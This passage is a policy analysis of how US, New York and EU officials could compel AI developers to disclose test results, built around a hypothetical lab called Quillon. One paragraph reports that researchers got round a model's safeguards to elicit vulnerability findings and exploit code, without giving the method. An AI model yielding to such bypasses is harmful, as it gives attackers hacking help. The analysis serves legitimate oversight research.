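Morton Salt predates civil investigative demands. The FTC made its demand in that case under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it order companies to file "annual or special" reports or to answer specific questions in writing. This power matters for AI because some of the most useful facts may not be in any document. An official could ask Quillon to list every test in which a model had crossed one of the danger thresholds in its safety framework, and Quillon would have to write the list even if the official didn't know that the July test had taken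 place.

Section 6(b) is also broader than a civil investigative demand, because the FTC can use it to study a company's organisation, conduct and practices without investigating a particular kind of violation. A company that still hasn't filed 30 days after receiving a notice owes a daily penalty, originally $100 and now several hundred dollars after adjustments for inflation. A large developer could easily afford that for years, so the FTC would need a court order to force an answer.

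The word "annual" could also matter, because the FTC could probably require yearly reports from the large AI developers. In the 1970s it used section 6(b) to collect yearly financial figures from several hundred large manufacturers, and it won in court after many of them objected. Reports from the AI developers would come close to a register of capabilities for every company the FTC already knew about, although a report filed in June would not have covered the July test.

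The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 also lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when that is needed to administer the Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. This power covers sworn testimony and inspections of a company's records and premises. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

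Officials have mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. The Commerce Department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, as the Institute for Law & AI noted. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on section 705 to get continuing reports from developers, which was unusual because earlier surveys had each described an industry at a single moment. Some Republicans and industry groups argued that a law about production could not support such a rule. The institute thought those arguments were weak but still considered the order an aggressive use of section 705 for peacetime.

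Ball and Frazier (2026) take a narrower view in *Kicking the Tires*. They describe the part of the Act that contains section 705 as a set of administrative provisions useful for finding weak points in supply chains, and they doubt that it would let the government compel a developer to submit a model for vetting. The two readings are easier to reconcile if one separates asking about a model from demanding the model itself. Asking what Quillon's testers found in July is close to an ordinary request for business records, while demanding the model goes much further. In Morton Salt, one of the companies warned that the FTC might next require car makers to file automobiles with their reports, and the Court said the FTC's power stopped well short of that.

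Section 705 may no longer be in force. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend it by five years. The Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions with no expiry date, and section 705 is not among them. Unless Congress extended the Act, officials have had no power under section 705 since 1 October. The Act had already lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. These lapses make section 705 a poor basis for monitoring an industry continuously, even if Congress revives it.

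The fourth power belongs to New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business, and under several more specific laws. Like other state attorneys general, she can demand documents and compel testimony before filing a lawsuit, as Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains. New York courts require slightly more than the federal test does, because the attorney general has to show some factual basis for the inquiry. An employee's complaint would normally be enough.

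| Power | Existing records | New written answers | Testimony | Purpose the agency needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | A possible unfair or deceptive practice, or antitrust violation |
| FTC special report, section 6(b) | Usually, alongside the answers | Yes | No | A study of companies' business, conduct or practices |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 (if in force) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Administering the Act, including surveys of industry |
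| New York attorney general's subpoena | Yes | Under some laws | Yes | Possible fraud or illegality under state law |

### New York's new enforcement unit

On 17 November 2026 James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) unit. It will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to its other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). That expertise may be as useful as the legal powers, because whoever reads a test log must be able to tell a routine result from an alarming one. But Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit is still recruiting its lawyers.

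In the past year, James's office has also gained the power to act against unfair and abusive practices, because New York widened a consumer protection statute that used to cover only deception, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). The office might now investigate a developer that sold a model with weak safeguards, even if the developer had said nothing false about them. From 1 January, the office will also be able to issue a subpoena over a suspected breach of the RAISE Act.

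In September, James asked people who work at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*). If the portal had existed in July, someone on Quillon's testing team could have used it, and a subpoena might have followed within weeks. This seems the most likely way for an official to hear about the test early, though it depends on one employee's willingness to take a risk.

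### What the FTC has learned about AI companies

The FTC has already used these powers on AI developers. On 25 January 2024 it sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave them 45 days to respond. To study how the big cloud companies' investments in AI developers affected competition, it asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, and information on the investors' say over matters such as product releases.

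On 17 January 2025, almost a year after the orders went out, Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired rights to a share of revenue or equity, and in some cases consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Some of the agreements gave the investors access to sensitive technical and business information.

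The FTC's inquiry into these partnerships was productive because it revealed terms that outsiders had mostly not seen. But the FTC had asked about competition, so a developer could have answered every question fully without disclosing even its most worrying test result, and officials learned very little about what the models could do.

Other FTC demands have come closer to questions of safety. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand to OpenAI that included a question about how the company assessed risks before releasing a model. In September 2025 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to seven companies about companion chatbots, asking how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers. These demands are good evidence that the FTC can ask about a company's testing. But both concerned harm to consumers, and the FTC would have more trouble explaining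 its interest in an unreleased model that only Quillon's staff were using.

### Where the powers run out

In August, before Quillon's model had any customers, the FTC had no advertising to check and no injured consumers, so it would have had a weak legal justification for a civil investigative demand. A section 6(b) order had a better chance, since it can cover a company's practices generally. Section 705 would have fitted the subject best, because a model that can attack networks clearly bears on national defence.

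To use any of these powers, an official must already know which company to ask, so they are little help with an obscure laboratory that has no sales. Timing is a problem even with famous companies. If an official had sent Quillon an order in March asking about dangerous test results, the company would have answered accurately in April that there were none.

An official can ask again, as in Morton Salt, which was about a second round of questions to companies that had already reported. But each new order takes staff time, and officials tend to focus on companies that have just been in the news. In December 2020 the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they used people's data. It published its staff report in September 2024, nearly four years later, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

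### The ten-person rule

The Paperwork Reduction Act is another obstacle for federal agencies. An agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies within 12 months must first get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The agency normally publishes its questions for 60 days of public comment, then submits them for a review that can take another 60 days. With drafting and revisions, the process often takes more than six months. If the agency skips it, nobody can be penalised for refusing to answer.

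An agency can avoid the rule by questioning nine or fewer companies, as the FTC often does in its studies. Its AI partnership inquiry had five recipients, its chatbot inquiry had seven, and its social media inquiry had nine.

An agency may need approval to question all the frontier developers, even though there are so few, because the regulations under the Act presume that a request to all or a substantial majority of an industry involves ten or more people. An agency that wrote to all six members of a six-company industry would therefore be presumed to need approval. It could try to rebut the presumption by showing that there were only six, but separately incorporated subsidiaries also count if the agency expects a company to pass the questions on to them.

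Agencies have better options, such as writing to only four of the six companies or asking each company different questions, since the rule covers only identical questions. The Office of Management and Budget can also approve urgent requests faster, for up to 180 days. The Act exempts both investigations of particular companies and the FTC's civil investigative demands, so it would not have delayed the demand to Quillon in January. It mostly hinders broad surveys, the kind of demand most likely to reveal something nobody suspected.

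A federal register of developers would normally need the same approval, because a reporting duty in a general rule is treated as covering ten people even if it covers fewer. One approval would let the agency use the form for up to three years. The Act doesn't bind states, so James can send identical questions to any number of companies.

### What Washington obtained in 2026 without a register

In 2026 the federal government learned more about frontier models through cooperation and pressure than it would have learned from either registration form. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release since 2024, and several other laboratories agreed to do so in May 2026, as the James Madison Institute noted. Government testers with access to the model itself can run experiments that the developer never thought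 of, which they could not do with documents alone.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) to make this more formal. It told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licence. Just Security pointed out that it could not lawfully have imposed one, because it invokes no statute that authorises one.

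Ten days later, the government took a much blunter step. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

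The letter notified Anthropic that it needed an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Both uses were new. The department had never treated access to a model over the internet as an export, and three of its published opinions suggested that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which implies that some legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the order.

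The letter did not require Anthropic to disclose anything. The information came during negotiations to lift the controls. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had removed them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose them.

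Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, sets out the company's commitments in more detail. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and technical staff to help them. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, send them its threat intelligence before publishing it, and provide computing power for government tests. If Quillon had made the same promises, officials would probably have found its model's hacking ability for themselves before October. They might still not have learned that the model was used internally over the summer, because the promise of early access is tied to release.

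The episode also shows the risk of acting on a single test result. Anthropic tried the prompts from Amazon's report on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. But an official who learns that a model can do something dangerous also needs to know whether older models can do it.

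On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The threat of similar treatment probably does make developers more likely to cooperate. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework the June order called for was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models it covers or what developers have to show.

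At a House hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, replied that companies now knew it had tools to limit the spread of their models. The threat of such limits is credible for a company with a product to sell, and perhaps even for one that keeps its model in-house, if Commerce treats access by foreign employees as an export. But Kessler's bureau can send a letter only to a developer it knows about, and it needs some reason to think the model is dangerous.

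## Examination: standing access without suspicion of wrongdoing

The examiners assigned to a large American bank routinely ask for its records, unlike officials who send subpoenas. If Quillon had such examiners, they might have found the July test result without suspecting the company of anything.

### How a bank examination works

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its handbook for examiners, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), explains that every midsize or large bank has a full-time examiner-in-charge, backed by teams of examiners. The OCC moves them between banks from time to time to keep them objective. Each bank must have a full examination every 12 or 18 months. At a large bank, examiners spread this work over the whole period and update their view of the bank's risks every quarter.

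When a bank starts to offer credit cards, the examiner-in-charge might schedule a review because the product is new, even if nobody has complained. The team asks for documents, which might include the lending policy, the minutes of the committee that approved the cards and a sample of customer files. At an opening meeting, the examiners explain what they will cover and check that the right staff will be available. They then interview those staff and test some of the files to see whether the bank's controls work as well as its managers think.

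In this case, the examiners find that the fraud checks miss a common kind of false application. They tell the bank's managers and directors in a confidential supervisory letter. The OCC's rating of the bank, from 1 (best) to 5, is also confidential. If the weakness is serious, the letter will include a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem that the bank must fix. The bank replies with a plan that sets deadlines and names the people responsible. Examiners later check that the bank has carried out the plan, and then that the fix lasts. The OCC can take enforcement action if the bank doesn't act, but if the bank does act, the public may never hear about the problem.

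In every cycle, OCC examiners must read at least some of the working papers of the bank's internal auditors, whose job is to find the bank's weaknesses. A similar requirement would matter a lot for AI. Quillon's nearest equivalent to internal auditors is the team that tests its models. An examiner who had to sample that team's records every quarter would probably have come across the July result by the autumn, and one who talked to the team regularly might have heard about it within days.

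Examiners can find problems that then go unfixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had underestimated some of the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it correct the ones they found.

### Where inspection ends and law enforcement begins

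The Supreme Court drew this line in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks, "in lieu of subpoena", for unpublished information about their lending to find out whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. Federal law reserves "visitorial powers" over national banks mainly for federal authorities, and the OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him.

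Visitation is an old word for this kind of oversight. The church could visit its own institutions, a charity's founder could visit it to check that it used his money properly, and the king could visit corporations. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion, published by FindLaw, contrasts visitation with a lawsuit. A state that sues a bank must survive a motion to dismiss and follow the court's rules on gathering evidence, and a judge can stop it from searching the bank's books for unknown wrongdoing. A visitor may inspect the books "at any time for any or no reason". The Court held that New York could sue national banks under its own laws but could not visit them.

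More surprisingly, the Court treated the attorney general's own subpoenas as visitation. Spitzer's successor, Andrew Cuomo, could sue the banks but not demand their records on his own authority. He would have relied on the same statute on repeated fraud or illegality that Letitia James could use against Quillon. The ruling doesn't stop her, because no federal law reserves oversight of AI developers to the federal government. It does suggest that a subpoena and an examination are closer in law than in practice. The practical difference is that James needs some factual basis for each inquiry and has nobody at Quillon who could tell her what to ask for.

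### The case for supervising AI developers

Some researchers want governments to oversee AI developers much as they oversee banks. Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion about how to act on it. A law would ban certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would then send regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another, but if they found serious risks they could delay a release or require changes to a model.

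Wills mainly argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Many of the worst risks are still speculative, so a government that writes strict rules now may restrict the wrong things. Supervisors could learn about the technology first and intervene later if they had to. He also expects supervisors to learn what abilities a company knows of but has not announced, and how its staff use its models. At Quillon, that would have covered both the July test and the internal use over the summer.

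*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong essay that builds on Wills's work, adds that companies can learn to satisfy a predictable form without reducing the risks behind it. It's harder to prepare for a supervisor who may ask about anything. The essay also considers how many staff such supervision would need. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. By the essay's count, three to six American companies develop frontier AI. Supervising six of them on the same scale would take 90 to 120 people, which is small for a federal agency but far more than DIGIT has.

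### Discretion and its costs

The discretion that makes supervisors useful also makes them hard to hold to account. A supervisor who can delay a product without pointing to a broken rule can treat two companies differently for bad reasons. Companies may not know how to comply, and an overzealous supervisor could block useful products. Much of the supervision would be confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was justified. Wills acknowledges these problems. In the abstract of his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he limits supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation would work, where supervision could achieve its aim, and where that aim is important enough to justify the risk of giving officials so much discretion.

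Supervisors can also become too friendly with the companies they oversee, particularly when those companies could pay them much more. The LessWrong essay quotes Wills's list of remedies, which includes moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. He also suggests examining one issue at several companies at once. This would suit AI well, because a team that compared how every developer tests for hacking ability would know whether Quillon's July result was unusual. Officials most needed to know the same thing about Fable 5 in June 2026.

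Supervisors who hold the companies' secrets would be an obvious target for hackers, so the essay proposes that supervisors study model weights at the developer's offices without taking copies away.

American bank regulators have recently limited their own discretion. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule that took effect on 2 November (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). It defines an unsafe practice largely by the material financial harm that the practice has caused or is likely to cause, and it sets uniform standards for matters requiring attention. The OCC (2026) explained that the rule puts material financial risks ahead of faults in policies, process and documentation. Banks will probably find their examiners more predictable. A similar rule would work badly for AI, at least for now. In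 July Quillon's model hadn't harmed anyone, and an examiner's most likely criticism would have been about process, for instance that the company had no plan for restricting who could use the model.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers over developers of general-purpose AI models that come closer to examination than anything in American law. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and other material that shows whether it is complying, even if the office doesn't suspect a violation (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

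Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer must provide access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and the office can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Before demanding access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own testing and safeguards. Under Article 93, the office can then require the developer to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to withdraw the model from the market.

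The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, and for Alphabet it would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act lists refusing information and refusing access among the violations that carry this maximum, although Christoph gives a lower one for them, 1% or €7.5 million.

These powers are still weaker than those of bank supervisors. The Commission has no resident staff at the developers, and it must explain the legal basis and purpose of each request. It also has few people to do this work. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

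The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to announce a request or an evaluation, so outsiders may learn of one only if it leads to a public decision. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines will take a while. That law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, that December. Two years later it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law. Christoph suggests that the AI Office could start by sending requests to every company that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so that requests would be routine and not a sign of trouble.

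The Commission might still have missed Quillon's test. The Act applies mainly to companies that put models on the European market, and it's unclear how far it covers models used only in-house. If Quillon already sold an older model in Europe, the office could have asked about the company's testing in general. Otherwise, it would have had little basis for a request before October.

### The nearest American equivalents

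No federal statute appears to give government staff a standing right to inspect companies simply because they develop AI. CAISI tests models with the developers' consent. The Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia because banks were moving data to Amazon's cloud. If a bank used Quillon's model to process its accounts, examiners might be able to ask how Quillon protected the bank's data, but they would have no obvious right to see tests of an unreleased model.

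New York's AI law gives DIGIT no express power to examine a developer, although DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services. The department's examiners inspect banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies, and its superintendent can issue subpoenas. But those powers come from the state's banking, insurance and financial services laws, and the legislature put the AI law in the General Business Law. If a DIGIT official turned up at Quillon and asked to see the test log, the company could probably refuse.

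The superintendent has a better argument for using subpoenas, since the department now administers the AI law. A developer would answer that the legislature granted the subpoena power for financial matters. DIGIT could try to settle the question with a rule, but section 1429 mentions additional "reporting or publication requirements", which is a weak basis for inspections. Having the legislature add an examination power to the law would be safer.

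Registration does give DIGIT one narrow way to compel evidence. The office must hold a hearing before it can penalise a developer for failing to register, and officials who preside over New York agency hearings can generally issue subpoenas. DIGIT could therefore probably obtain Quillon's computing and revenue records to prove that the company had to register. It couldn't use the hearing to get the July result, which is irrelevant to that question.

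### Private assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The later parts of the FRONTIER Act would have private organisations do most of the inspecting. Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives text covers only very large frontier developers, those that over 36 months have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an assessor licensed by the under secretary. The assessor would continuously review how well the company managed catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff.

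The assessor must report at least every six months, to the under secretary and the company at the same time. If it concludes that a model's new abilities invalidate an earlier favourable finding, it must report that within seven days. If it thinks the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend or restrict the model, even inside the company. If Quillon had been large enough and its assessor had taken the July result seriously, an official could have read about the test in July or August.

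A company chooses its own assessor and may prefer a lenient one. To counter this, the bill takes away an assessor's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the assessor had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives assessors a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. The threat of being sued would have been another reason, but the bill protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

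The bill would give officials themselves no subpoena power and no right to enter a developer's offices, but they could still compel information in two ways. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or after a significant change in risk, and a developer that refused could owe up to $1 million a day. The under secretary and the U.S. Attorney General could also ask the developer and the assessor for the full report and its supporting materials, which could include a test log. The bill's list of penalties doesn't cover a refusal to hand over supporting materials, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order the handover.

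Smaller companies that meet the registration test would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. An auditor at Quillon might read the July log, but if the company had tested the model as its framework required, the audit report could record only that it had complied.

Section 8, which contains the power to suspend models, might also reduce what officials learn by other means. It would make these emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could rule out some uses of export controls like the one in June 2026. Anthropic promised early access as a result of the negotiation over those controls.

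### Other bills, and a voluntary version

Anthropic has drafted a bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. If registration there works as it does for developers in New York, the government would know who the evaluators were but wouldn't vouch for their competence. The FRONTIER Act is stricter, because an assessor can't get a licence until the under secretary has approved its methods and found it independent of the industry. This stricter process would also be slower, since the very large developers would have until a year after the first licence is issued to hire an assessor.

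The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, through a programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, supply code, training data and model weights. The Act would ban them from deploying a model without complying, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Under the Act, government testers could have discovered that Quillon's model could break into networks even if the company's own team had missed it. But the ban would apply only to deployment, so Quillon's staff might still have used the model all summer before the tests were finished.

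A voluntary arrangement already resembles resident examination. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. People with this kind of access could learn of a surprising test result at about the same time as the company's researchers. No American law now guarantees that to any official.

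METR's staff have access comparable to a bank examiner's, but they can't order Anthropic to fix a problem, and the company could presumably end the arrangement. *Who Can Say No?*, a 2026 paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, warns that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory that might have to abandon years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. It proposes that investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers require supervision as a condition of doing business. It also notes that bank supervision is a weaker model once the work crosses a border, which is a problem for government examiners too.

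### Whether inspectors would need a warrant

A law that sent government examiners into AI companies would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The Supreme Court has made an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy.

The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars and asked the owner for his licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither, so they checked serial numbers in the yard and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the warrantless search, but held that such inspections require a substantial government interest and a real need to proceed without warrants. The statute must also serve some of the functions of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting when, where and what officers can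 inspect.

The Court was much stricter in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down, by five votes to four, a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest records to any police officer who asked. A hotelkeeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months, and the Court ruled against the ordinance because hotels had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before they faced punishment. The Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Los Angeles hotels needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but the majority thought that if such general rules were enough, almost any business would qualify.

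Registration alone would therefore almost certainly not make AI a closely regulated industry. In *Burger*, the Court counted junkyard owners' duty to register in favour of the inspections, but the owners also had to keep detailed records of their vehicles, and the state had regulated their trade and related ones for many years. New York's AI form requires little beyond names, owners and contacts, which is less than many hotels have to provide.

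The government would have a better argument if it combined registration with safety frameworks, incident reports and regular assessments. The majority in *Patel* also treated danger as relevant, observing that hotels, unlike the four recognised industries, pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. The AI industry's newness need not defeat the argument either. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned mines, the Court said that a test based only on a long history of regulation would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. Even so, a court that has recognised only four industries may be reluctant to add a fifth whose most sensitive records are on servers, where an inspector can often ask for them to be preserved.

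Routine reporting requirements can raise the same problem. In January 2019 a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and its competitors hand over data on their hosts every month. The judge found that the law probably authorized unreasonable searches, because it demanded so much data without any individual suspicion. A request for one set of test results from each developer would be much easier to defend than a demand for all their internal logs.

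Congress could avoid most of this difficulty by giving companies a chance to object before they had to comply, as *Patel* requires. If examiners wanted to enter without notice, they could get an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a violation. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that workplace safety inspectors could get one by showing that they had chosen a business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. If the plan had been to visit every large frontier developer each summer, examiners could have gone to Quillon in August without suspecting it of anything.

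## What registration added in finance, company ownership and food safety

In October 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted three to two to require most hedge fund managers to register. The majority wanted a census of the industry and the right to examine it, while the two dissenters thought the agency's existing powers and data held by others were enough. Sceptics of AI registers now make much the same argument. The hedge fund rule is a useful test of that argument because a court struck the rule down in 2006 and Congress brought registration back in 2010, so economists could measure what changed each time. Registers of company owners and food factories offer less evidence, but they help show how slow subpoenas can be and how quickly a list goes out of date.

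### What the SEC could already find out about hedge funds

A hedge fund pools money from wealthy people and institutions. Its manager, whom American law calls an adviser, can borrow and bet against share prices in ways that mutual funds mostly can't. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 exempted advisers with fewer than 15 clients from registration if they did not advertise to the public. From 1985 the SEC let advisers count a whole fund as one client, so a firm could manage billions of dollars for hundreds of investors without registering. In *Registration Under the Advisers Act of Certain Hedge Fund Advisers*, the SEC's majority estimated that the industry held about $870 billion in some 7,000 funds. It had to rely on private surveys, which often conflicted.

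The SEC could already subpoena unregistered advisers, and the law against fraud covered them. Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, who dissented from the SEC rule, pointed out that the staff had just used the subpoena power to demand documents from unregistered advisers for a study of the industry. For that study, the staff reviewed information from 65 advisers who ran more than 650 funds with over $160 billion, according to Mondo Visione's *SEC Chairman Donaldson Releases Staff Report on Hedge Funds*. That was roughly a quarter of the staff's estimate of the industry's assets at the time.

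But the SEC had no authority to examine an exempt adviser, and this was the majority's main concern. The majority wrote that without examinations, the agency relied almost entirely on bringing cases after investors had lost their money. Registered advisers would have to open their records to examiners, appoint a chief compliance officer and file Form ADV, a public form about their owners, clients, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. The SEC could also refuse to register people with serious criminal records.

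The majority cited eight fraud cases against hedge fund advisers that had already registered, five of them uncovered by examiners, as evidence that examinations work. The dissenters gave those five less weight because a complaint from New York's attorney general had prompted one of the examinations, and the problem in another case had gone undetected for seven years. They added that most of the 51 hedge fund cases of the previous five years involved advisers who were too small for the new rule, had already registered or should have done so, and that an outright swindler would not register.

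The dissenters also doubted that the SEC could carry out the examinations. It had about 495 staff to examine more than 8,000 advisers and roughly as many mutual funds, and the rule would add over 1,000 advisers. The majority estimated that each firm would spend $45,000 to set up its compliance system, a small sum for most hedge funds but a large one for a firm with two employees.

Glassman and Atkins said they would support a census of all hedge funds. Some industry representatives had proposed a yearly statement listing each adviser's funds, owners, assets and brokers, and possibly its performance, which Form ADV doesn't cover. The majority rejected this proposal because it didn't include a right to examine advisers. It also rejected a plan to gather the information from existing reports by brokers and other regulators, because the staff would spend a lot of time on it and still not know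 how many funds there were.

### The court's objection

Phillip Goldstein, a hedge fund manager, sued the SEC. The 15-client exemption was in the statute, so the SEC couldn't abolish it and had instead told advisers to count every investor in a fund as a client. On 23 June 2006 a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel threw out that counting rule in *Goldstein, Phillip, et al v. SEC* (2006).

The judges reasoned that an adviser owes its clients a duty of loyalty, and can't owe one both to a fund and to each of its investors. If a fund is close to bankruptcy, for example, the adviser should tell the fund how to stay solvent, but good advice to an investor would be to sell. The judges also thought that a fund's importance to the markets depends more on its assets and debts than on how many investors it has. They accepted that the SEC might understandably want "a hook on which to hang more comprehensive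 regulation", but held that it couldn't create one by changing the meaning of "client".

The SEC's chairman announced in August that the agency would not seek further review (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Advisers who had registered because of the rule could withdraw until the end of January 2007. *Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2013) reports that more than half of them stayed registered. They had already paid the initial costs, and some of their investors had come to expect registration. Their decision to stay is fairly good evidence that the burden was bearable, at least for them.

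### What the short-lived rule revealed

In the 2006 fiscal year, the SEC examined 1,346 registered advisers, of whom 321 advised hedge funds (Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC and Registered Hedge Fund Investment Advisors*). Dimmock and Gerken, citing the Government Accountability Office, report that 294 of the 321 received letters listing deficiencies and that examiners found 23 cases of fraud. The letters are weak evidence, because most advisers get one after an examination. The fraud cases are stronger evidence, since they amount to 7% of the hedge fund advisers examined, in an industry whose defenders had argued that fraud was rare. However, some of those firms had probably registered before the rule, so the SEC could have examined them without it.

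The filings themselves had a more mixed record. *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk* (Goetzmann) describes a study of the forms that hedge fund advisers filed in February 2006. Signs of operational risk, meaning the danger of losses through bad management or dishonesty, tended to appear alongside disclosed conflicts of interest, so the forms did contain useful information. But riskier funds also had less borrowed money and fewer outside owners, which suggests that lenders and part-owners had already spotted the problems, so the disclosure may have been redundant for them. An SEC official, however, couldn't normally see what a fund's bank knew, so the form could still give the government new information.

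### Registration returns, with confidential reports

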